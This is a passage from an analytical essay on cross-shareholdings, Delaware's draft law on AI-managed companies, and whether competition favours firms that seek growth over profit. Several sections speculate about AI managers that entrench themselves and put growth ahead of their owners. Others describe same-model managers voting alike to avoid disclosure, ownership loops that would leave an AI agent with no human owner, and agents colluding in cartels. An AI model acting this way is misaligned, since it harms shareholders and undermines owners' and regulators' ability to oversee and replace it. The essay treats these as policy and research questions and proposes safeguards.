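A larger group of firms can avoid the rule by holding smaller stakes in one another. If four firms each hold 20% of the other three, their combined stake in each firm is again 60%. Each firm is again worth 250, and outsiders cast 40% of the votes. But no firm directly holds more than 20% of any other. Counting indirect holdings, however long the chain of ownership, raises that to only about 42%, so on the wording of the law all four could vote their shares.

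A court might stop them anyway. In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), Delaware's Chancellor Allen was willing to apply the rule to a corporation that held 95% of another's equity but only about 9% of its votes. Judges are also suspicious of directors who spend company money to keep themselves in office. It is uncertain whether that would be enough against four separate companies, each with a plausible business reason for its investment.

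Other countries set lower limits. In Japan, if one company holds a quarter or more of another, the second cannot vote its shares in the first. In Germany, restrictions begin when each of two companies holds more than a quarter of the other. Four firms that each held 20% of each of the others would escape both rules. Korea's rule would cover them because it applies to stakes above 10%, but seven firms that each held exactly 10% of each of the others would avoid it and could still together hold 60% of every firm in the group.

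Managers can use a voting ban against shareholders. In January 2025 Young Poong, the largest shareholder in the metals company Korea Zinc, tried to take control of the company's board. The day before the shareholders' meeting, a subsidiary of Korea Zinc bought just over 10% of Young Poong, and Korea Zinc then refused to count Young Poong's votes, about a quarter of the total. A court later rejected this move because the subsidiary had the wrong legal form, but it allowed a second version before the annual meeting in March.

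### Japan, Germany and Korea

Japanese companies built up friendly shareholdings after the Second World War, at first to keep out corporate raiders and later foreign buyers. By the NLI Research Institute's estimates, "stable" shareholders, such as banks, insurers and business partners, held about 46% of the stock market by value in 1987. Strictly mutual holdings made up about 18%. Most individual stakes were small, and the law limited a bank to 5% of any one company, but the friendly shareholders rarely sold or voted against management.

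This arrangement declined because it became too expensive, not because shareholders voted against it. Share prices collapsed after 1989, the banks needed capital, and new accounting rules made companies report their holdings at market value. By 2003 stable holdings had fallen to about 24% and mutual holdings to under 8%.

The German insurers Allianz and Munich Re each owned about a quarter of the other for many years. Neither had much reason to sell, because tax would have taken around half of the gain on shares bought decades earlier. Germany stopped taxing such gains in 2002, and within about five years both insurers had sold most of their shares in each other.

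Korea's ownership loops helped founding families control their business groups. The government banned direct cross-shareholdings inside the largest groups in 1987, so the groups used longer chains. In 2018 the parts maker Hyundai Mobis owned about 21% of Hyundai Motor, which owned about 34% of Kia, which owned about 17% of Mobis. In 2013, according to the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the families that headed large groups held about 4% of the shares on average, but together with group companies they held over half.

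Since July 2014 Korea has banned new ownership loops in its largest business groups, while letting existing ones remain. Korea's Fair Trade Commission counted 97,658 loops in 2013, 483 in the middle of 2014 and 41 in April 2018. These counts exaggerate the change, because over 95,000 of the 2013 loops belonged to one group, Lotte, where a few small stakes linked the same companies by thousands of overlapping paths. Selling those stakes removed most of the loops but left the family in control.

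In all three countries, people were in control, either families or managers who protected one another. The arrangements ended mostly because of outside pressure from taxes, accounting rules and a shortage of capital. A shortage of capital would not affect an AI-managed firm that financed itself, so its shareholders would depend more on the government.

### What protected managers did

Ikeda, Inoue and Watanabe (2018), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, found that Japanese managers protected by friendly shareholders tended to avoid difficult decisions, such as large investments and restructuring. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported similar behavior among American managers after takeover laws protected them.

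The Korean evidence is closer to Galbraith's prediction. *Corporate Governance and Firm Profitability* (Joh, 2003) studied over 5,800 Korean firms from 1993 to 1997 and found lower profits where the controlling shareholder's share of the votes most exceeded their share of the ownership. *The Structure and Formation of Business Groups* (Almeida, Park, Subrahmanyam and colleagues, 2011) found that the firms Korean families used to buy other firms traded at a discount, which it attributes to shareholders expecting those firms to make more acquisitions that would destroy value.

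None of this proves that the shareholdings caused the poor results. A family may choose to keep its best businesses in the firms where it gets a larger share of the profit. Japan's economy also grew fastest in the decades when its companies were building up stable shareholdings. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that managers whom nobody can vote out do what suits them, which meant caution in Japan and expansion in Korea.

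### Allies that run on the same model

Four firms can protect one another only while they stay loyal. In the earlier example, the outsiders hold 40% and cannot outvote management even if they are unanimous, but they gain a majority if one of the three allies joins them with its 20%. A bidder would therefore try to buy one ally's stake at a good price. Japanese companies resisted such offers partly because selling a partner's shares would have damaged a business relationship worth more than the profit.

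AI managers might be less loyal to allied firms. The agents in Andon Labs' simulations broke pricing agreements when doing so was profitable, and a manager that cared only about its own firm's profit would probably sell its shares in an ally to a bidder who offered enough. A manager that favoured growth would have more reason to refuse, because it might need its allies' votes if a bidder tried to take over its own firm.

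The allies would also be harder to identify if their AI managers were copies of one model. American law requires an investor to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company, and it treats investors who agree to act together as a single investor. If thirteen firms each held exactly 5% of each of the others, they would together control 60% of the votes in each firm, but none would cross the threshold alone. If their managers never communicated but voted alike because they reasoned alike, a regulator might find no agreement that required disclosure.

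### Companies without a human owner

Outsiders in a cross-shareholding still own the assets, even if they cannot control them. Legal scholars have also imagined companies that nobody owns. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 story of the Personless Corporation, a widget manufacturer. The company goes public, its founders retire and professional managers take over. It then buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that this would change little in law. The company could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it would keep supporting political candidates and giving to local charities.

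The buyback is the weakest part of the scenario. A company cannot vote its own shares, so each purchase gives the remaining shareholders a larger part of the vote. The owner of the last share would hold all the votes and could replace the management instead of selling.

Shawn Bayern found a method that needs no buyback, described in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero Member LLC* (2014) and later articles. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can largely set its rules as they like in an operating agreement. A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain piece of software decides, and then withdraws. The software would then control a legal person, though it would not be one itself. Many American statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90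 days, but Bayern argued that under some of them the agreement could override this.

The possibility alarmed Lynn LoPucki, who argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that existing law already allowed software to control companies and that criminals would find such companies useful. The threat of prison would not deter software, which could also move its business to another legal entity or country. American states generally did not require companies to reveal who controlled them. LoPucki did not expect the states to tighten their laws, because they compete for the fees that companies pay.

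Matthew Scherer objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern misreads the statutes. The statutes are written for companies with members, and a court would be unlikely to accept that a gap in the rules lets a company operate without them. It is also unclear who could enforce the operating agreement, which is a contract, after the only human party had left. Scherer's legal argument seems stronger, but it would matter only if somebody brought a case. A company with no members has no owner to sue it, so creditors or the state would have to notice the problem and act.

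### The draft law in Delaware

Delaware officials have proposed a legal form for companies managed by AI. The idea began with a resolution of the state legislature, after which a subcommittee started designing a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies can get exemptions from some rules (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member.

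The draft blocks Bayern's route because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no members, and the operating agreement cannot change that. A member that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt automatically stops being a member, so the software could not keep the business after its owner is gone.

An AIC can never have more than one member, and the member can sell only its whole interest, to one buyer. Scattered shareholders therefore cannot own an AIC directly, but they could own one through a parent company, because the member may be a Delaware corporation, partnership, trust or LLC. The general rules would also let an individual be the member, but only entities can apply to join the trial. Almost every AIC's first owner would therefore be a company, whose shareholders would depend on its managers to use the member's rights.

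Those rights are strong. The member can replace the management by designating a new AI agent, and must designate one within 30 days if the AIC has none. Applicants for the trial also have to swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent. But the member has to run the business itself until a successor is in place, which could be difficult if it has no staff who know how to do so. A court can dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an agent. The member can therefore replace one AI manager with another, but cannot put people back in charge permanently without giving up the AIC.

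The member can also change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and must amend the operating agreement only if the change would make its summary of them wrong. Few owners of human-managed companies have had comparable power over their executives. However, a member that rented a closed model could change only its instructions.

Either the agent or the member can decide to pay out cash, so the member is better placed than ordinary shareholders, who have to wait for the board. After the payment, an AIC must remain "adequately capitalized", which includes having enough capital for the businesses it is in. If it falls short, the member has to put in more, and creditors can enforce this.

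An AI manager that favoured growth could use this rule against its owner. Suppose an AIC has $10 million of capital, exactly what it needs, and earns $3 million in a year. If the agent has signed so many new contracts that the business now needs $15 million, the member collects none of the $3 million and owes the company another $2 million. A member that doesn't pay may also lose its protection from liability for what the AIC does. The member could prevent this by instructing the agent not to expand, if the agent obeyed, or end it by dissolving the AIC at any time.

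The member can read any record the AIC keeps, and the agent has to document each of its actions in a signed record. This is much more than shareholders can usually demand. The member's right does not cover the AI supplier's records of how it trained the model, and it would not help the parent company's own shareholders, because it belongs to the member. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the draft would also exempt many of the records that companies give the state from Delaware's freedom of information law.

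### A loop through an ordinary company

An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, so two AICs could not own each other directly. But the draft does not restrict who may own a company that is an AIC's member.

Suppose a founder sets up an ordinary LLC, and the LLC becomes the only member of an AIC. The AIC does well, has $10 million in cash, and buys the LLC from the founder for $4 million. Each company now owns the other. The AIC still has a member, so it does not dissolve, and that member isn't an AIC. The LLC has a member too. No human owns either company, and if the AIC manages the LLC, the AI agent can exercise the LLC's power, as the AIC's member, to choose the AI agent.

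Under the earlier formula, when each firm held 60% of the other, it was worth its assets divided by 1 − 0.6, and outsiders owned all of the value. If the holdings are 100%, the formula divides by zero. There are no outsiders, so the $6 million left in the AIC belongs only to the two companies.

GovTech reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said agentic AI could be used to buy companies, but probably not to start an LLC, because of the "human touches" involved. That would not be a problem here, since a human founder starts the LLC. Using an ordinary corporation as the member would be harder, because it would normally need a human director. The member also has to name a human contact, who could be an employee with no stake in the business.

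Such a loop would probably not last long during the trial. Each test must finish within 24 months, and the purchase would have to fit the AIC's declared purpose. The committee in charge can add conditions, and the state can order an AIC to dissolve if its activities are contrary to public policy. The greater risk comes after the trial, because Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move the AIC into the state's permanent law if it works, according to Spotlight Delaware.

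Legislators could prevent circular ownership by forbidding an AIC to hold any direct or indirect interest in its own member. They would need an exception for trivial stakes, since an AIC that bought an index fund might own a tiny part of a listed parent. A 5% limit for each AIC could be evaded in the same way as section 160(c), so the limit would have to apply to the combined holdings of all AICs.

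### Supporters, critics and a congressional inquiry

The bill's supporters are mainly concerned with outsiders who deal with an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal form would make an agent's conduct traceable and give injured parties somebody to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore if the United States provides no legal form for it. John Nay has an interest in the framework's success because he runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind it.

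Delaware also has a financial incentive. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as calling a new kind of entity "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki had predicted that states would find such fees hard to resist.

Critics have focused on the liability shield. The member generally does not owe the AIC's debts unless it has underfunded the company, used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or let it stray outside its stated purpose. The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker considers this too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator*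 films. He also says the law professor Ann Lipton doubts that the shield would work as intended.

On October 26 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. In its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the committee gave potential harm and a lack of transparency as its reasons for the inquiry. TechSpot reports that Comer warned the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. However, the Democrat Robert Garcia is due to replace Comer soon, as Sprunt (2026) reported in November in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*. Garcia may have other priorities.

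The bill had not reached the legislature by November 19, according to Quinn. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. They could still add a clause on who may own the member, although ownership has hardly come up in the public debate.

### The vote that would settle it

For listed companies, a contested vote would be the decisive evidence. Suppose four AI-managed firms each hold 20% of the others, as in the earlier example, and a bidder offers 325 for one of them when it is worth 250. Nearly all the outside shareholders accept. Each ally's stake is worth 50, and the bidder offers 65 for it. If an ally sells, the bidder gets a majority and the shareholdings have not protected the management. If all three refuse, each giving up a gain of 15 for its own shareholders, and the courts let their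 votes count, the outsiders cannot replace the management of a firm they own.

An ally might have a good reason to refuse, such as a supply contract that the bidder would cancel. Researchers would therefore need to see the forecasts behind the refusal, compare the refusal with how human managers responded to similar offers, and check whether the allies ran on the same model. If firms with different AI managers sold and firms with the same one refused, regulators would have grounds to count the second group's shares as a single holding.

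## Whether competition would favour firms that seek growth over profit

AI-managed firms could come to ignore their shareholders even if no manager wanted growth and the firms had no allies to block a takeover. If firms that keep their profit grow faster than firms that pay it out, they will in time hold most of the capital. Competition would then select for growth, whereas economists have more often argued that it selects for profit.

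### The argument that markets select for profit

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could safely assume that firms maximize profit, even if managers never think in those terms. As Dutta and Radner (1999) recount in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Friedman thought that a business that happened to behave as if it were maximizing its returns would prosper and expand. Any other business would lose resources and could survive only if outsiders kept adding more. On this view, an AI manager's goals would not matter, because the market would remove managers whose goals led their firms away from maximizing profit.

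Three years earlier, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had made the more modest claim that a firm needs to make some profit to survive, but not the most it could, and only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight.

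Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses a coin once a second for eight hours a day. A pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An AI-managed firm that had lasted for decades would therefore prove little about its manager without knowledge of how many similar firms had started.

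Neither Friedman nor Alchian modelled how profit turns into growth. Sidney Winter did so from the 1960s, later with Richard Nelson, by assuming that firms expand out of retained earnings. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), the most profitable firms take over in these models, but only because prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology. Nelson and Winter themselves raised the problem that the most profitable way to run a firm may depend on market conditions, which change as firms grow and shrink. Blume and Easley later showed that once prices can move, the process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

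A more basic problem is that profit in Nelson and Winter's models means what a firm earns, but shareholders benefit only from what they can eventually take out of it.

### Why a firm that serves its owners may not last

Dutta and Radner built a model around that difference. In it, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average and add to its capital, from which the owners can withdraw money at any time. The firm fails if its capital runs out. They define maximizing profit as maximizing the expected value of the owners' future withdrawals, with later withdrawals counting for less.

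They proved that the owners do best by capping the firm's capital. The firm pays out nothing while its capital is below the cap, and pays out any capital above it. A larger reserve would make failure less likely, but beyond the cap the owners value the extra safety less than the cash. Because the reserve can never exceed the cap, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up, so a firm that does the best it can for its owners is certain to fail in the end.

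A firm that pays out a fixed sum below its average earnings can last forever, because its reserve tends to grow. If it starts with capital y, earns m a year on average with variance s, and pays out w, then

chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

If a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and its owners require a 10% return, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a best ceiling of about $57 million for its cash reserves. If the firm starts with that much and follows the best policy, it is worth $100 million to its owners but lasts only about 28 years on average. If it instead pays out a steady $8 million a year, it has a 44% chance of never failing but is worth only about $64 million to its owners.

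If 100 profit-maximizing firms and 100 other firms started every year, the number of profit-maximizing firms would level off at about 2,750, because failures would eventually match new arrivals. About 44 of each year's other firms would survive permanently, so nearly all firms would eventually be ones that did not maximize profit. Investors would still have financed these firms, provided that the firms could expect to pay the going rate of return and keep some money in reserve.

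By the same reasoning, an AI manager whose training left it aiming to stay in operation would tend to outlast one that faithfully maximized payouts. After a century, most AI-managed firms might be run by the first kind, even if boards had installed equal numbers of both.

This gives shareholders limited reason for alarm, because the owners of the failed firms had taken their money out first and were better off than the owners of the survivors. The model also favours caution more than growth, since a firm can survive by holding a large cash reserve. It measures success by the number of surviving firms rather than by their capital. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which firms that aim only to survive come to dominate the population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. They also left out takeovers, which they expected to restrain firms that hoard too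 much cash, though not to stop them entirely if bids are expensive.

### Two firms after thirty years

Selection for growth is easier to see if earnings are certain. Firms A and B each start with $100 million. A earns 10% a year on its capital, retains 40% of that and pays out the rest, so it grows by 4% a year. B earns only 8% but retains everything, so it grows by 8%. After 30 years A has $324 million and B has just over $1 billion, or 76% of their joint capital, although B earned a lower return on its capital every year.

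However, A's owners have also received $336 million in dividends. If they had immediately invested each dividend in similar firms, their total holdings would have grown by 10% a year, or 17.4 times in all. Competition therefore favours firms that seek growth only if owners spend their dividends.

| Share of dividends that A's owners reinvest at 10% | Growth of all they own in 30 years | B's share of the joint capital |
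|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times | 76% |
| One third | 5.7 times | 64% |
| Two thirds | 10.1 times | 50% |
| All | 17.4 times | 37% |

A's owners can keep up with B by reinvesting two thirds of their dividends, which leaves them a fifth of the firm's profit to spend. Many wealthy people could manage that. A pension fund that has to pay pensions might not be able to, and a tax of more than a third on dividends would let B pull ahead even if A's owners spent nothing. Keeping up also requires investments that earn 10%, which A's owners may struggle to find if A pays dividends because it has run out of good projects.

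Research on investors supports the idea that thrift determines who ends up with the capital. Blume and Easley describe markets in which the investor who saves the most, and divides the savings among assets according to the true odds, eventually owns everything. A rational investor who prefers to spend more can end up with nothing. In some markets, over-optimistic investors win because they push prices so high that sensible ones decide to save less.

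B is in effect a saver that never spends. So is a pair of companies that own each other and have no human owner, so such loops are more worrying over a century than over a year. But B's billion dollars does not show that its shareholders did well, because unlike A's owners, they could not choose between spending and saving. By Marris's formula, investors who expected B to retain all its earnings forever would value its shares at nothing, so B could last 30 years only if nobody could take it over.

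### Whether firms can evolve

A and B never changed their behaviour, yet the typical dollar of capital ended up under different management. Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative growth

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Here the trait is the share of profit a firm retains. Its average, weighted by each firm's capital, starts at 70%, halfway between firm A's 40% and firm B's 100%. Because B grows faster, the average rises to 70.6% after one year and 85% after thirty.

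Competition can only favour a policy that some firm already follows. Living things also produce new traits, pass them on, and add further ones over thousands of generations. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that corporations cannot do this. They compete, and incompetent ones go bankrupt, but a company's character comes largely from its leading people, who cannot be copied when it spins off a new business. If each new company kept only half of what distinguished its parent, a great-great-grandchild would keep about 6%. By contrast, DNA copying introduces roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Yudkowsky therefore attributed the complicated features of companies to human design, with bankruptcy as a crude filter afterwards.

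This argument is convincing for complicated features, but a preference for growth may not be complicated. A commenter on the post pointed out that a single round of selection can have dramatic results if it favours a trait that already exists, even one that is rare at first. A firm's retention rate is one number, and B overtook A without any descendants.

AI might also remove the obstacle that Yudkowsky described. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that firms staffed entirely by AI could copy themselves, because their workers, managers and accumulated know-how would all be software. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. A firm could also make a hundred copies of an AI Elon Musk and give each $100 million and a different industry. Successful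 teams would become templates for new firms, and firms would evolve much faster. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

Patel expects the conflict of interest between employees and the company to vanish, but thinks the one between AI managers and outside shareholders would get worse, because the managers would know everything about the business while shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Patel also agrees with the writer Gwern Branwen that a firm's internal planning has to be checked against some outside measure of success, which in a market is profit and loss. That measure would show whether an AI manager had misjudged its customers, but not whether shareholders ever received the profit.

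Easy copying could also help shareholders. In Dutta and Radner's model, Friedman's argument does hold in one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no investor would then put money into a less productive one. If AI made firm A that easy to copy, its owners could always reinvest their dividends at 10%, and new investors would have no reason to finance B.

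The outcome then depends on who pays for the copies. Investors can choose to fund the firms that reward them, but B would copy itself using its own retained earnings. The copying would also be imperfect. Patel expects industry-specific knowledge and data to become a firm's main protection against imitators. In Dutta and Radner's model, a delay in copying is enough to let firms that don't maximize profit find investors.

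### Selection among AI systems

Selection could act on AI models as well as on firms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection needs only three conditions, which AI systems are likely to meet: they differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. The systems do not have to reproduce, since developers build on successful models and competitors imitate them.

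Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will generally do better, so more companies will copy it. A system may also spread because it appears useful to the people who choose it, even if it isn't.

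The pursuit of growth could spread among AI managers in much the same way. If an AI supplier charged firms in proportion to their capital, B would be paying about three times as much as A after 30 years. If the supplier trained its next model on customers' records, and bigger firms produced proportionally more of them, 76% would come from B, whose manager never paid a dividend. The supplier could end up with a model that favoured growth without anyone there having intended it.

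Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, do not find Hendrycks's argument compelling as it stands. They reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it matters how far somebody directs it from above. In a talk called *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could select AI systems for helpfulness even in a highly competitive race. The dispute continues. Three biologists and AI scholars defended the danger of "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS, and Boudry describes his reply to them in *What Does AI Want?*

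Domestication seems a good comparison for models that customers choose, since a model that openly defied its users would not sell. But a sheepdog obeys the shepherd even if someone else owns the sheep. Similarly, executives who choose an AI manager may favour models that serve their own interests rather than those of shareholders.

The comparison with breeding fits firms less well than it fits AI models. A breeder controls which animals have offspring, and investors have similar power over a firm that needs their money. Nobody has that power over a firm like B, which finances its own growth. Boudry and Friederich's criticism is therefore stronger against the idea that selection would produce selfish AI models than against the idea that it would favour growth among self-financing firms.

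### What customers punish and what they ignore

Customers buy elsewhere when waste raises a firm's prices, but they ignore what the firm does with its profit. Suppose two delivery companies have the same costs and prices, and each makes a $10 million profit. One pays the profit to its shareholders, while the other spends it on new depots or on computing for its AI manager's own purposes. Customers have no reason to prefer either company.

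Economists sometimes reply that fierce competition leaves no profit to misuse. Blume and Easley quote Stephen Enke, who argued in 1951 that only firms whose policies were close to the best possible would earn the "normal profits necessary for survival". Normal profit includes the return investors require on their capital. A firm has to pay that return only when it needs new money, so a self-financing firm can keep it.

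Competition could even favour the firm that treats its shareholders worse. Suppose two firms each have $100 million of capital and running costs of $50 million a year. The first pays its shareholders 10% of its capital each year, so it needs sales of $60 million. The second pays its shareholders nothing, so it can sell the same goods for $55 million and still grow by 5% a year. Customers will go to the second firm, much as they might if its workers had accepted lower wages.

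The pressure on companies to delegate to AI managers would therefore protect shareholders against extravagance, but it would do much less to get profits paid out to them. Growth would eventually limit itself, because extra output pushes prices down. If A's and B's returns fell by the same number of percentage points, and A kept retaining 40% of its profit, B would outgrow A until A was earning about 3.3% and B about 1.3%. This limit would do little for either firm's shareholders, who could have earned 10% elsewhere.

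All this assumes that firms have to accept the market price. Firms with market power can influence it, and Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that profit maximisers may then be at a disadvantage. A firm can act in a way that lowers its own profit but lowers its competitors' profits more. If two firms each make $10 million and one floods the market, its profit might fall to $7 million and the other's to $4 million. The first firm is then less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than its competitor. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful", but an AI manager that pursued size would do the same thing even if it had no wish to harm competitors.

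Collusion between pricing algorithms would weaken competition in a different way, by letting wasteful firms survive. Suppose two shops each make $100 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price slightly, it takes all the customers and makes nearly $200 a day until the other responds. If a human competitor took a month to notice, the first shop would gain about $3,000. If an algorithm matched the cut within a minute, the gain would be about seven cents, and both shops would then be stuck with the lower price. With such algorithms, neither shop has much reason to cut its price, even if the two have never communicated. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it might not cover this kind of collusion.

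If collusion raised a firm's return from 10% to 15%, its manager could waste a third of the profit and still report a respectable 10%. The firm would also have more cash to retain. In Andon Labs' simulations, AI agents readily formed cartels but did not always stick to them.

A manager that wanted growth would also be a difficult partner in keeping prices high, because firms that do so have to limit their sales. It might therefore keep the high price in its own market and use the profits to expand into others, much as the oil companies did with their windfall in the 1970s. Shareholders could then face both waste in the old business, because competition there is too weak to prevent it, and overinvestment in new ones.

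### Following the dividends

Researchers could check whether competition selects for growth in an industry with many AI-managed firms by recording each firm's profit, the share it retained and its growth rate. Suppose the average share of profit retained, weighted by capital, rose from 60% to 70%. If no firm had changed its policy, the faster growth of the firms that retained more would explain the whole rise. If every firm had started to retain more in the same month, a model update would be a more likely cause.

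Firms that retained more of their profits would be putting growth ahead of profit only if they also earned a lower return than shareholders could get elsewhere, as B did. Otherwise, their growth might be in shareholders' interests. Comparing them with human-managed firms in the same industry would show whether AI management made any difference.

To settle the question, researchers would have to trace the dividends that firms like A paid and add whatever their owners reinvested, in any industry, to the capital those owners already held. Ten years would be long enough to see a difference. If A's owners spent all their dividends, B's share of the joint capital would rise from 50% to 59% over that period. If they reinvested everything at 10%, B's share would fall to 45%, even though B itself would still be growing faster than A.
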